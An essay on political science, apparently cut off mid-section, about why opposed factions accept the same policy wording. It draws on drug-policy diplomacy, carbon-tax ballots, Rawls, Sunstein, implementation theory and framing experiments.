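# What makes a technology policy framing acceptable to opposed factions

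## What it means for opponents to accept the same framing

In March 2009, governments meeting in Vienna adopted by consensus a United Nations declaration on drug policy, in which they promised to work towards treatment, care and "related support services" for people who inject drugs. Immediately afterwards, Germany's delegate announced on behalf of 26 states that they would interpret "related support services" to include harm reduction, which means limiting the damage that drugs do to people who keep using them, for example by supplying clean needles. Delegates from Russia, Colombia, Cuba, Sri Lanka and elsewhere objected, according to the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs' *Report on the fifty-second session* (2009). All these governments had accepted the same words, but it is much less clear whether they had accepted the same policy.

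A policy's framing is the name its advocates give it, the problem they say it solves and the reasons they offer for it. Factions are organised groups with a lasting stake in a dispute, such as parties, professions, movements or blocs of states. They usually fight over framings, but opposed factions occasionally accept the same one, as has happened in drug policy, in the oversight of biological research that could also help someone make a weapon, in talks on autonomous weapons and in the regulation of advanced AI. This raises the questions of why it happens and whether the vague wording that often helps factions agree only postpones their dispute until someone has to apply it.

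### The parts of a proposal

A proposal has at least four parts, and a faction can accept any of them while refusing the rest. The label is the policy's name. The stated reasons are the arguments its advocates make in public. The measures are the actions the policy permits, funds, requires or forbids. The interpreting body is the court, agency, funder, committee or official that decides what the words cover in a given case.

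Two attempts to put a price on carbon in Washington State show that a policy's label, stated aims and use of revenue can change while its core measure stays nearly the same. Both proposed a charge on carbon emissions starting at $15 a ton. In 2016 a small group led by the economist Yoram Bauman called the charge a tax and proposed to return the money through a lower sales tax and other cuts, hoping to win moderates and conservatives as well as liberals. In 2018 a progressive coalition called it a fee, promoted it as a means to social and environmental justice, earmarked the revenue for green projects and proposed a public board to oversee the spending. Voters rejected both, with 40.8% supporting the first and 43.4% the second. Anderson, Marinescu and Shor (2019), in *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?*, compared the results by precinct. The 2018 version did 3.3 points better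 in liberal precincts and only 0.7 points worse in conservative ones, so the version designed to attract conservatives gained almost no extra support from them. The comparison is imperfect because opponents spent about $1.4 million in 2016 and $31.6 million in 2018, and the two plans differed in substance as well as presentation.

Factions can also accept the same measure but disagree about its label. At the 2009 meeting, the chairman of a round table presented an outcome that listed needle exchange programmes among the services worth providing, while Colombia's delegate opposed any allusion to the term "harm reduction". Agreement on the label also does little to ensure agreement on measures. Bewley-Taylor (2012) observes in *Soft defection and the domestic normalization of harm reduction* that people use "harm reduction" for a principle, an ideology, a set of interventions and a movement.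 Two governments could therefore both endorse harm reduction and run quite different clinics.

People can also support the same measure for different reasons. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, a set of lectures on how law works among people who disagree about basic values, gives the example of protecting endangered species. Some people want to protect them out of duty to nature, some to keep ecosystems stable, and some because an obscure plant may yield a medicine.

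Factions most easily overlook the body that will interpret the text. Sunstein notes that legislators have often managed to create a regulatory agency only by agreeing on a word such as "feasible" or "reasonable" and leaving its meaning to people who took no part in the bargain. Rival factions may each think this a good deal because each expects to influence the agency. Sometimes the text does not settle who decides what it means. In the 2009 declaration reproduced in the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs' *Outcome of the high-level segment of the fifty-second session* (2009), the states made their support services subject both to the international drug conventions, which an international board monitors, and to national legislation, which each government writes for itself.

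### Four kinds of acceptance

"Accept" can also mean several things. A respondent can approve of a proposal in a survey, and a leader can endorse it in public. A legislature, an electorate or a conference of states can vote for a text, or let it pass by consensus, which shows only that nobody objected strongly enough to stop it. The people bound by a text can comply with it for years. These acts involve different people and place very different burdens on them, so evidence of one is weak evidence of another.

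The best-measured gap is the one between surveys and votes. Jonathan Robinson, John Sides and Christopher Warshaw matched the results of about 200 US state ballot initiatives with estimates of opinion in the same states, work Robinson described in an interview for Grossmann's *When public opinion goes to the ballot box* (2022). The two correlate at between 0.6 and 0.7, so surveys are a fair guide to which ideas are more popular, but they are a much worse guide to how many votes an idea will get. In Nevada an estimated 86% of people supported background checks on all gun sales, yet a measure to require them won only 50.4% of the vote in 2016. Popular conservative proposals, such as requiring parental consent for a minor's abortion, also had less support at the ballot box than in surveys.

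Part of the gap seems to arise because survey questions seldom remind people that they would be changing the law. When the researchers added such a reminder in an experiment, support fell, mostly among people who had been unsure or only mildly in favour, but this did not account for the whole gap. Morris (2021) suggests in *Yes, you can generally trust issue polling* that the gap may also arise because pollsters question all adults, who lean slightly more liberal than the people who turn out. That could explain the shortfall on gun control, but not why support for conservative proposals shrinks too.

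Surveys can be inaccurate even when they ask about a specific law. The American Prospect (2011) collected 438 survey questions about state measures in upcoming elections, from 2003 to 2010, and found that they missed the result by 7.8 points on average. Still, surveys should not be dismissed. In response to a critic of issue polling, a contributor to The Hill pointed out that background checks won in three of the four states where the critic had found support for them lacking.

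A weakness of surveys that matters more for the study of factions is that they count individuals, and a majority of individuals can include very few members of the opposing camp. Carbon taxes are an example. In national surveys, half of Americans supported taxing carbon-based fuels in 2016, and 68% supported a carbon tax on fossil-fuel companies in 2018. Anderson and colleagues surveyed 3,000 people online and found that support for Washington's 2018 initiative was 20 points lower among the state's residents than among similar people elsewhere. They found no such gap on eleven other environmental policies, so they attribute the difference to the real campaigns in the state. But they also found that ideology, inferred from votes on other issues, accounted for about 90% of the variation between precincts.

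A public endorsement is better evidence of a later vote, at least when it is for a specific text. Members of the US Congress can cosponsor a bill, which means formally signing on as supporters. Bernhard and Sulkin (2013), in *Commitment and Consequences*, treat this as a pledge that makes deals credible and predict that members will rarely go back on it. *Representation, Competing Principals, and Waffling on Bills in US Legislatures* (2016) also describes reversals as rare, though in 2010 six Republican senators voted against a national commission on fiscal reform that they had cosponsored. A leader who praises a label such as "responsible innovation" has not committed to a particular vote.

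The largest gap seems to be between voting for a measure and complying with it. Researchers questioned informants in four high-income countries about the World Health Organization's global code on recruiting health workers from abroad, eleven months after its adoption and again after four years. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* reports that both times, most informants saw no significant change in policy as a direct result of the code. This may not show non-compliance, since a country whose practice already fitted the code would have had nothing to change, but it does fit a wider pattern. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* cites research by Hoffman and colleagues which found that treaties outside trade and finance often fell short of their aims, and that enforcement was the main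 thing drafters could adjust.

Compliance is also the hardest kind of acceptance to observe. States mostly assess their own readiness for epidemics, and critics routinely question the results, as *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* acknowledges. A government may report that it meets every requirement without having changed anything. Another may comply for years with a rule it voted against, because a court or a funder forces it to.

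### Ambiguity about measures and silence about reasons

Suppose a city council requires the police to give "adequate notice" before they use face-recognition cameras. The police chief takes this to mean a page on the department's website, while a civil-liberties group takes it to mean a sign under every camera. The wording is ambiguous, so both readings are reasonable. Both sides support the ordinance, but they have supported different measures.

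Suppose instead that the council orders the police to delete every image after 72 hours and gives no reason. The civil-liberties group supports the rule because it fears surveillance, the police union because old images expose officers to lawsuits, and the budget office because storage costs money. None of them has persuaded the others, and none needs to, since an officer with a three-day-old image knows exactly what to do.

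Sunstein makes the same distinction. People who agree on racial equality but disagree about affirmative action have what he calls an incompletely specified agreement. People who agree that a 60 mph limit makes sense and applies to a particular driver, without sharing any theory of punishment, agree on an outcome. Sunstein is most interested in agreement on outcomes, which *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) presents as a source of social stability. The term *incompletely theorized agreement* has since spread beyond law, and *Bridging the Gap* (2021) recommends this kind of agreement to people who work on the near-term problems of AI and people who work on the long-term ones. A coalition magnet, Béland and Cox's term for an ambiguous idea that advocates use to unite groups with different interests, relies instead on incompletely specified agreement, because each group can find its own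 measures in the idea.

Real texts often combine silence about reasons with ambiguity about what has been agreed. Lewis recalls the philosopher Jacques Maritain's explanation that supporters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights could agree on a list of rights "provided no one asks us why". But a short list of rights also leaves open much of what each right requires a government to do, and a dispute over that would come from ambiguity, whatever the signatories thought justified the rights.

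Silence about reasons is probably the safer of the two, but it still carries risk. Suppose a defence lawyer asks the police to keep an image past the 72 hours because it may clear her client, a situation the council never considered. A judge who wants to make an exception will have to ask what the rule was for, and the old coalition has three different answers.

### Disagreements that return and disagreements that are new

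Opponents sometimes quarrel after an agreement because its wording had hidden a dispute they already had. In *How Policy-Making Affects Implementation*, Winter (1986) argues from the case of Danish disablement pensions that problems in carrying out a policy can begin with how it was made, and expects failure more often when the policy's goals are vague or missing. But ambiguity is not to blame when factions quarrel over things that no drafter could have settled.

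The most useful evidence dates from before the agreement. If drafts, failed amendments or minutes show that the same factions already disagreed about the measure they later dispute, then an old disagreement has returned. The 2009 dispute clearly meets this test. Cuba's delegate recalled that harm reduction was discussed at length during the negotiations without consensus, and Colombia's delegate said much the same.

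It also matters what set the dispute off. A hidden disagreement can surface as soon as someone has to apply the words. In the invented city, the police chief publishes a web page and the civil-liberties group demands signs, each defending the reading of "adequate notice" it had when it supported the ordinance. If a study then found that the cameras misidentify people far more often than anyone had supposed, and the group asked for a ban, that disagreement would be new. The evidence would have changed the group's position, because no reading of "adequate notice" included a ban.

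Disputes that arise after a change of government are harder to classify as old or new. A new mayor who insists that a web page is enough may only be repeating what her party believed at the time of the vote, in which case the dispute is old. If the party wanted signs then and has since changed its mind, the dispute is new. Telling which is true requires a record of what the party believed earlier, and often there is none, because negotiators who want a deal have good reason to keep their doubts to themselves. The lack of a record is therefore weak evidence that a dispute is new. Hindsight can lead to the opposite mistake, since almost any quarrel can look predictable once it has happened. To call a dispute old, the earlier record has to show that the factions disagreed about the measure itself, not just that they were generally hostile to each other.

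### What each kind of evidence can observe

Experiments on wording measure approval. They isolate the effect of a name or a reason better than any other evidence does, because the researcher controls what each person reads, but most of their subjects will never have to apply the words. Negotiating records preserve drafts, objections and statements of interpretation. They are the best place to find a disagreement that existed before adoption, but they end too early to show what anyone did afterwards. Bills and orders tie endorsements and votes to an exact text. Programme records, such as budgets, permits and inspection reports, come closest to showing compliance. They show how an interpreting body read the words in practice, but seldom what persuaded anyone to agree to them.

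Comparative studies follow one idea through several countries or decades and can detect when a dispute returns. They depend heavily on the scholar's judgement that the idea, rather than money or an election, held a coalition together. Theory supplies expectations rather than observations, for instance that an exact rule with unstated reasons will outlast a vague one. Records and experiments can then support or contradict those expectations.

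## Theories of shared wording and later dispute

Scholars have defended several explanations of what holds an agreement between opponents together: a principle they all endorse, a decision they can all live with, a common way of working, an attractive word or an overlap of interests. The choice matters because each explanation implies a different way for the agreement to fail.

### Shared principles and shared decisions

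The political philosopher John Rawls set the most demanding standard in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987). He tried to explain how a constitutional democracy can last when its citizens hold religious and moral views that they will never reconcile, and argued that they can endorse the same principles of justice for different reasons. In his main example, religious believers support basic liberties because their faith teaches toleration, followers of Kant or Mill support them because they prize autonomy or individuality, and a third group values them as political principles without deriving them from any wider doctrine. Rawls compares the shared principles to theorems that follow from several sets of premises.

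Rawls contrasts an overlapping consensus with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each party keeps only while it benefits. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should suppress heresy, so either side would have abandoned toleration once it had enough power. Rawls's test is therefore whether a party would keep supporting the arrangement after becoming strong enough to do without it, as a party to an overlapping consensus would.

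Rawls also thinks that a truce can grow into a consensus. People first accept toleration reluctantly, because the alternative is endless civil strife. Most of them hold their wider beliefs loosely and never work out whether toleration follows from those beliefs. As they see what toleration achieves and see others keeping to it, they begin to trust those others. If they later notice a conflict between toleration and their faith, they may well adjust the faith. Rawls suggests that it is hard to believe that people with whom one has long cooperated on fair terms are damned. He offers this account as a conjecture and expects the process to take generations.

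Applying this to technology policy requires some caution, because Rawls is writing about the basic institutions of a society and accepts that ordinary policy within them may rest on a convergence of interests. He also calls agreement on a conception of justice "worthless" unless citizens agree how to assess evidence and decide what the principles require in particular situations. He wants the content of basic liberties fixed once and for all, since a group that refuses to settle the question may be hoping to reopen it when its position improves.

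Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements on outcomes don't require a shared principle. He opens his lectures with John Stuart Mill's remark that people who differ over their ultimate standard often agree about secondary ends. Sunstein (2007) uses the term more broadly in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, applying it both to agreement on abstract formulas, such as freedom of speech, and to agreement on particular doctrines and practices. He thinks people need the formulas to make a constitution and the particular agreements to live under one.

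Agreements on particular outcomes settle the measures that abstract formulas such as "adequate notice" leave open. Sunstein's lectures end by suggesting that such agreements matter far beyond law, including in democratic discussion. Courts have an advantage over most political forums, however, because a judge has to decide the case and the loser has to obey. A legislature that cannot agree on an outcome can decline to act, so opponents there are under less pressure to find a decision they can share.

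### Shared objects and attractive words

Sociologists of science have argued that people can work together with even less in common. In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, a study of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California, Star and Griesemer (1989) conclude that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation". Annie Alexander, an heiress and amateur naturalist, founded the museum in 1908 and wanted to preserve a record of California's wildlife. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence about how the environment shapes evolution. The university wanted prestige and outside funding, amateur collectors wanted camping trips and specimens, and trappers wanted cash.

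Grinnell got usable data from these collectors by standardising their methods rather than their beliefs. They had to record exactly where they caught each animal, including the county and altitude, and he even instructed them to pay attention to their punctuation, but they did not need a view on evolution. This agreement on method resembles Sunstein's agreement on an outcome, since both specify what people will do without requiring them to share reasons for doing it.

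The same study introduced the idea of a boundary object, something that stays recognisable wherever people use it but that each group can adapt to its own purposes. The clearest examples are the maps of California, which showed trails and campsites for collectors and ecological zones for biologists, but had the same outline. The museum's indexed collection was another boundary object, because people could borrow from it without discussing their reasons. The concept of a species, which describes no individual animal exactly, and the standard form that collectors filled in were also boundary objects.

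A phrase in a treaty resembles a boundary object in that each faction can interpret it differently. Star (2010), in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, objected that people who borrowed the concept had concentrated on this flexibility and neglected its other two elements. These are the practical arrangements that give an object its structure, and the way people move between a loose common version and their own precise ones. She added that the concept is not useful at every scale. When a conference adopts a flexible phrase and does no further work with it, the phrase lacks those other two elements.

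The museum also benefited because most participants wanted to preserve California's nature, and money secured the cooperation of the rest. Their uses were compatible, since each group could draw its own map of California. Star and Griesemer mention a contrasting case in Mongolia, where local people held fossil beds sacred. They used the fossils for geomancy and sometimes dissolved and drank them, which made those fossils impossible to study. Palaeontologists prized the same fossils but could not get at them.

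Béland and Cox's theory is closer to ordinary politics. They define a coalition magnet as an ambiguous idea that powerful policy entrepreneurs use to build a coalition for a policy they promote. Their examples are sustainability, social inclusion and solidarity. The entrepreneurs are essential to the theory because many vague ideas attract nobody. But they also make the theory harder to test, because when a skilled and well-placed politician builds a coalition around a vague word, it is difficult to tell how much the word contributed.

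In *How ideas matter in public policy*, Swinkels reviewed 71 articles and found that about a fifth treated ideas mainly as strategic tools for building coalitions and shaping agendas. Most of the articles did not specify their research design, how they collected data or how they analysed it, which makes their findings harder to check.

### Interests before words

A rival explanation is that the factions already want the same measure, for their own reasons, and the framing comes later. The economist Bruce Yandle came to this view after reviewing proposed US regulations in the 1970s and finding, to his surprise, that some industries feared he would get rid of costly rules that applied to them. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this by comparison with laws against Sunday alcohol sales, which two groups support without having to persuade each other. Baptists support them on moral grounds,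 and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors must close for the day.

By 1999 he had more examples. The US Clean Air Act of 1977 required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, which remove pollutants from exhaust gases, even if the plant burned clean coal. Most environmental groups welcomed this, and so did groups tied to high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, whose western competitors sold cleaner coal. In the 1990s, rules to protect the northern spotted owl restricted logging on 320,000 acres belonging to the timber company Weyerhaeuser. They also closed more than five million acres of federal timberland to logging, which drove up the price of wood. Weyerhaeuser's first-quarter earnings rose by 81% in a year.

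Coalitions of bootleggers and Baptists depend on exact wording. Yandle notes in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that the bootleggers usually support a rule because of its details, while the Baptists may care more about its principle. A ban on Sunday drinking would ruin the bootleggers' trade, so they want a ban on Sunday selling, and they can rely on the Baptists to monitor its enforcement. A vague rule would hinder a company that wants to shut out a particular competitor.

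If interests come first, the moral arguments should change as politics change, while the underlying pattern stays the same. Dudley (2018), in *Bootleggers & Baptists*, drew on her experience in several US administrations and found something like this. The alliance of moral and commercial interests was universal, but the winning moral arguments varied dramatically between administrations. Yandle still thinks framing matters. He wrote in 1999 that neither moral appeals nor campaign contributions are enough alone, so he differs from Béland and Cox mainly on whether interests or framing comes first.

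His theory is also rather too easy to confirm. He himself notes that people who know about bootleggers and Baptists seem to find them everywhere. Almost any regulation makes somebody richer, so finding a beneficiary afterwards does not show that the money built the coalition. It would be better evidence if the beneficiary had lobbied for the profitable clause before the law passed.

### After adoption

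Richard Matland's *Synthesizing the Implementation Literature* (1995) tried to reconcile the top-down and bottom-up schools of research on how governments carry out policy. It sorts policies by how ambiguous they are and how much conflict surrounds them. This produces four types of implementation, with a different factor influencing the outcome of each.

| Type | Ambiguity | Conflict | What mostly decides the outcome |
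|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Low | Low | Whether the responsible body has enough money, information and authority |
| Political | Low | High | Which side has the power to enforce its wishes |
| Experimental | High | Low | Who takes part in each place, and the conditions there |
| Symbolic | High | High | Which coalition is stronger locally |

The order to delete face-recognition images after 72 hours would fall under administrative implementation, and "adequate notice" under symbolic implementation. If a national law required "adequate notice" in every city, cities with strong civil-liberties groups would probably put up signs and the others would publish web pages. Zahariadis and Exadaktylos (2016), who studied higher education in Greece, likewise expect the strength of local coalitions to shape the outcome when ambiguity and conflict are both high, because ambiguity lets the people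 who put a law into practice interpret it.

Matland's categories are hard to apply to agreements between opponents, because a vague text can pass by consensus while the factions remain as far apart as ever. Such a policy is symbolic, but anyone who judges conflict by the vote will class it as experimental and expect local variation that others can learn from. Here too, the record from before the vote is a better guide to the level of conflict.

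Christopher Pollitt and Peter Hupe worry more about inaction than open conflict. In 2011 they criticised "magic concepts", their term for powerful but vague ideas, such as governance and accountability, whose appeal depends on their breadth. Richardson, Durose and colleagues (2025) write in *How should policy actors respond to buzzwords?* that making such a concept more precise may reduce its appeal, but leaving it vague can hide a conflict or delay a necessary debate.

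Their own example is the belief that "prevention is better than cure", which British governments have repeatedly rediscovered since before the Second World War. In English health policy, prevention can mean anything from tackling the social causes of illness to telling people to change their habits. Nearly everyone supports it, but action and investment lag far behind. Two of the researchers held eight focus groups with 61 people working on the latest attempt, and they use these discussions as an illustration rather than a full case study. The example suggests that silence after an agreement is hard to interpret, since the policy may be working or nobody may have tried to carry it out.

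Richardson and colleagues describe three responses to a vague idea, none of which fully resolves the vagueness. Someone in authority can define the idea, which makes progress measurable but may drive away supporters who had a different version in mind. The people involved can deliberate until they agree on a meaning, though they might never act. Or they can start work and let the meaning emerge from practice, in which case some will just relabel what they were already doing. Richardson and colleagues stress that reducing ambiguity is an exercise of power rather than a question of finding the correct definition.

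### Whether ambiguity buys time

The usual defence of ambiguity is that it lets people start working together before they have settled everything. They may then learn which measures work and come to trust one another. Richardson and colleagues list buying time as an advantage of deliberation when the facts are uncertain or people disagree, though they warn that it can become disguised inaction. At Grinnell's museum, agreements about method gradually made new kinds of joint work possible. Rawls's account of toleration after the Reformation describes a similar progression over a much longer period.

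But that account supports exact agreements better than ambiguous ones. In Rawls's psychology, trust grows when people see that others intend to do their part. If the text is ambiguous, each side can sincerely believe it is doing its part while the other sees a breach. The police chief who publishes a web page thinks the department has given adequate notice, but the civil-liberties group concludes that the police cannot be trusted. An exact rule, such as deletion within 72 hours, would have given both groups a record of promises kept.

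Ambiguous wording is more likely to build trust when people soon agree on a practice that makes the words precise, or when they can act on different readings without obstructing each other. It can also help if the factions' aims change over time. How much their aims would have to change depends on how far apart the factions are and how badly they need a policy.

### A model with two factions

Suppose two factions have to settle how strictly to regulate something, on a scale from 0 to 10. Faction A wants 0 and faction B wants 10. Each loses one point for every step between the policy it wants and the one the interpreting body applies, so if the body applies a policy at 3, A loses 3 points and B loses 7. If there is no policy, both factions lose the same number of points.

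If that amount is 7, A can accept any policy up to 7 and B any policy from 3 upwards. Both can accept any application from 3 to 7, so they might as well write down an exact number, such as 5. Ambiguity would only add risk, because if an official took a vague text to mean 1, B would lose 9 points, which is worse than having no policy. Rawls's religious truce probably resembles this case, since the alternative was endless strife.

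Suppose faction A wants a policy applied at 0, faction B wants it applied at 10, and each loses one point for every point of distance from its ideal. If each would lose 4 points without a policy, A will accept only 4 or less and B only 6 or more, so no exact text can win the support of both. An ambiguous text can win both votes if A expects the interpreting body to apply it at 3 and B expects 7, because each then expects to lose 3 points instead of 4.

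At least one faction will regret agreeing to the shared wording. Wherever the policy lands between 0 and 10, the two factions' losses add up to 10, whereas without a policy they would have lost 4 each, or 8 in total. At least one faction must therefore lose more than 4. If the interpreting body applies the text at 3, A loses 3 and B loses 7. If it applies the text at 5, both lose 5 and would have been better off with no policy.

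Ambiguity gets the text passed only because the factions have different beliefs about how the body will apply it. Suppose instead that both think the body is equally likely to choose 2 or 8. A's expected loss is the average of 2 and 8, which is 5, and so is B's. That is no better than the midpoint and worse than 4, so both vote no. Any other forecast they share fails too, because their expected losses still add up to 10, so at least one faction's is 5 or more.

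More generally, if each faction loses *c* when there is no policy, then to vote for one, A must expect an average application of *c* or less and B must expect 10 − *c* or more. Their forecasts must therefore differ by at least 10 − 2*c*, with each leaning towards its own side, so the necessary gap is larger when the factions have less need of a policy. The gap must be at least 2 when *c* is 4, and no gap is necessary when *c* is 5 or more.

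All this assumes that losses grow in proportion to distance. A faction that especially fears a large defeat would like an uncertain text even less. One that cares mainly about winning outright might accept a gamble on 2 or 8 that, according to the model, it should refuse.

The model also omits side payments. When each faction loses 4 points from having no policy, payments between A and B cannot make an exact agreement acceptable to both, because together they lose 2 points more with one than without one. An outsider could make it acceptable by making up those 2 points, much as Alexander's money paid for the trappers' help.

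The model also omits learning and changing preferences, which provide the best case for delay. If experience moved A's preferred policy from 0 to 2, an application at 6 would give each faction a loss of 4, which both could just accept. A crisis that increased each faction's loss under no policy from 4 to 5 would make the midpoint acceptable without changing either faction's ideal policy. Neither change is certain, and a bad first experience might push the factions further apart.

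The model also does not cover who controls the interpreting body. It takes the factions' forecasts as given, but real factions try to make their forecasts come true by lobbying over appointments, budgets and rules of procedure. A faction that expects to control the body may be right, in which case only its opponent has made a mistake.

Finally, the model assumes that one application binds everybody. If each government applies the words at home and does not care what the others do, A can have 0, B can have 10 and neither loses anything. The agreement may then last because it requires little of each government.

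### Where the predictions differ

A change in the balance of power should distinguish an overlapping consensus from a truce. If a faction gains enough power to overturn an agreement that disadvantages it in some way, but keeps the agreement anyway, that favours Rawls's explanation. Yandle would look for a change in who benefits. He lists new technology, population movements, changing costs and new information as reasons groups that once wanted a regulation may turn against it. He argues that newer technologies helped undermine AT&T's protected telephone monopoly in the United States because they opened up fields that the rules barred the company from entering, and those fields promised more growth than its regulated business. On his account, a coalition can break up even if its wording and the official interpretation stay the same.

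Changing a policy's label but not its measures should show how much the wording matters. If Béland and Cox are right, a skilled advocate can use an ambiguous label to bring in factions that would otherwise stay away. If support depends mostly on interests, the organised groups that stand to gain or lose should hardly change their positions, even if members of the public who know little about the policy change theirs.

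The theories also disagree about what happens when someone makes an ambiguous text more precise. Pollitt and Hupe would expect a magic concept to lose some of its appeal, and the coalition-magnet theory implies the same. Yandle's bootleggers should support the text more strongly if the new details suit them. The kind of agreement Sunstein describes, on a particular outcome, should survive because it already specified what people had to do. In the two-faction model, factions that badly need a policy can agree on a number, but factions that can manage without one will find that they had never really agreed.

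Matland's theory implies that the people who carry out an ambiguous policy on a divisive subject will adopt different measures in different places, depending on which faction is stronger locally. Star and Griesemer's study of a museum suggests that such variety can be harmless when each group keeps to its own work. Where a single decision binds both factions, the model predicts that they will divide along the same lines as before the vote, and that the losing side will want to repeal the policy or leave it rather than just correct how it is interpreted. Pollitt and Hupe's critique raises the possibility that the factions will have little to dispute because the concept never becomes a budget or a rule.

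How disputes change over time should distinguish the optimistic theories from the others. If ambiguity leads to learning and trust, disputes over the wording should become rarer as the factions gain experience working together, even among those that lost the early decisions. But the faction that lost the first decision will have as much reason to want repeal ten years later as it had at first if the factions' preferences and their need for a policy stay the same.

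## Experiments on names, moral arguments and party endorsements

The coalition-magnet theory implies that an attractive label can win people over. If so, experiments on the public should detect the effect. Researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a proposal and then ask how much they support it, so any difference too large to be chance must come from the wording. But participants usually answer within minutes of reading, so most experiments measure only a first reaction.

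### The same facility under two names

At a supervised consumption site, people take drugs they have already bought while medical staff watch for overdoses. Barry, Sherman and McGinty (2018) asked Americans about legalising such sites in their community. They found 29% in favour when the sites were called "safe consumption sites" and 45% when they were called "overdose prevention sites". According to Social Work Today (2018), they ran two surveys of more than 1,000 people each, drawn from the same representative panel, and changed only the name.

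How much of the 16-point gap the name caused is uncertain, because respondents weren't randomly assigned to the two names. The Recovery Research Institute's *Language matters* reports that 1,004 people answered the question about safe consumption sites in July 2017 and 1,010 answered the one about overdose prevention sites in November. Between the two surveys, in late October, the US government declared the opioid crisis a public health emergency, which may have increased support for any measure against overdoses. The completion rate also fell from 70% to 59%, so the second group may have differed from the first. Sampling error on the gap is only about four points either way, so chance alone almost certainly doesn't explain it.

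The newer name did better whichever party respondents identified with. The difference was not statistically significant among Black respondents, people aged 30 to 44, people who had not finished high school or those with household incomes under $25,000. These groups were smaller than the full sample, so the surveys may have missed an effect.

Socia, Stone and colleagues (2021), in *Focus on prevention*, tested the name in an experiment with 1,200 US adults. They compared "overdose prevention sites" with "safe injection facilities", and also varied whether people read about the sites' benefits for crime control, their benefits for public health or neither, making six versions in all. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance reports that "overdose prevention sites" won more support, and that the name influenced people more than the extra information did. This confirms the direction of the earlier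 result but not its size, because the older name was also different.

Respondents were consistently less supportive of sites in their own community than of sites in the United States in general. People who thought of opioid addiction as a national epidemic were more favourable to sites nationally but less favourable to one nearby, while those who saw a local epidemic were more willing to have a local site. A similar gap appeared in Providence, Rhode Island, shortly before the country's first state-sanctioned site opened there. Brown University's *Three-quarters of survey respondents supported an overdose prevention center in their neighborhood* (2025) reports that 74% of the people surveyed in the neighbourhood supported a centre there, and 81% supported one elsewhere in the city. The gap matters because every site has to be in someone's community, so a name could win majority support nationally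 and still leave a city council facing the same local opposition.

The name may appeal to people because it reminds them of death. Jones and Foster (2025) tested a similar idea in two randomised trials with 536 US adults, described in the Recovery Research Institute's *Can humanizing stories boost support for harm reduction?* In one trial, people who read a sympathetic story about someone who had become addicted to heroin blamed addiction less on personal choice than people who read only statistics. But they were no more willing to support needle exchanges, supervised sites or the other measures in the survey. In the other trial, everyone read a sympathetic story, and those whose version ended in a fatal overdose supported the measures slightly more. Reducing the stigma of drug use and increasing support for drug policies may therefore require different messages.

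An experiment on economic policy suggests that a new name may work mainly by replacing an unpopular one. *Americans favor predistributive over redistributive economic policies* compared support for the same policies when they were described as predistribution, which means making market incomes more equal, and as redistribution, which means transferring money afterwards. Support was about 3 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, for the predistributive description. The difference was 4.9 points among Republicans and 1.2 among Democrats, and the Democratic figure could easily have been chance. But the predistributive description did no better than a control description, while the redistributive one reduced support by 2.8 points. Average support was close to 70 in every condition, so the wording changed how much people liked policies that most of them already favoured.

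### Whether a better name misleads

The term "overdose prevention site" describes the benefit but omits the drug use, so someone might support a site and then be shocked to learn what happens inside. The name influenced people more than added information did, which gives this objection some weight because it suggests that extra facts may not undo a first impression.

Susan Sherman, one of the researchers behind the 2017 surveys, defended the name in VICE's *Call safe consumption sites overdose prevention sites instead*. She argued that it lets people discuss a service with a good record in other countries without "starting with alienating language". The surveys give her argument some support, because both groups read the same definition of the facility, so those who supported overdose prevention sites had more than a name to go on. The older name isn't neutral either, since "safe consumption"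 can sound like official approval of drug use. Nobody has shown that people who reject a site under that name understand it better.

This is a good defence of the surveys, but it is less convincing for a campaign, where many people will see the name and never read a definition. Asking respondents what they think happens at the site would help. If fewer people who saw the newer name knew that visitors take illegal drugs there, some of its extra support would come from a misunderstanding and might disappear when the site opened.

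New York City's government used a similar name, Overdose Prevention Centers, in its 2018 plan to open four sites. But opponents need not use the name advocates prefer, and the US government has officially rejected even the broader label "harm reduction".

### Arguments from the opponent's values

Moral reframing means arguing for a policy using its opponents' values. It draws on moral foundations theory, according to which liberals judge right and wrong mainly by care and fairness, while conservatives give more weight than liberals do to loyalty, authority and purity. Environmental campaigners, for example, usually talk about harm. *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives’ Pro-Environmentalism?* (Kim, Hammond and Milfont, 2023) describes a message that Feinberg and Willer wrote in 2013, which called pollution disgusting and urged people to preserve the purity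 of the places they live in. It made conservatives more favourable to environmental legislation and more inclined to believe in global warming than a message about harm did.

The same two researchers then studied how people argue with opponents without guidance. They asked 93 liberals to write a case for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives, and offered them a chance of a $50 bonus if they succeeded. Only 9% appealed to a value that conservatives hold more strongly, while 34% contradicted one, for instance by telling readers that their religion should play no part in the law. Similarly, only 8% of 84 conservatives used a liberal value when trying to persuade liberals to make English the official language of the United States.

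They next gave people ready-made arguments on four disputes and measured support on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Policy | Participants | Reframed argument | Compared with | Gain among the targeted opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act | 258 | Purity: uninsured people spread disease | Fairness | 0.38 among conservatives |
| High military spending | 306 | Fairness: the military helps poor people advance | Loyalty and authority | 0.52 among liberals |
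| Same-sex marriage | 261 | Loyalty: gay couples are patriotic Americans | Fairness | 0.58 among conservatives |
| English as the official language | 278 | Fairness: immigrants would face less discrimination | An article about neckties | 0.42 among liberals |

The marriage study also included a neutral article about skiing. Conservatives who read the loyalty argument were about half a point more supportive than those who read about skiing, so the loyalty argument increased their support and didn't merely offend them less than the fairness argument. They also said the loyalty argument fitted their values better, which is how moral reframing is supposed to work.

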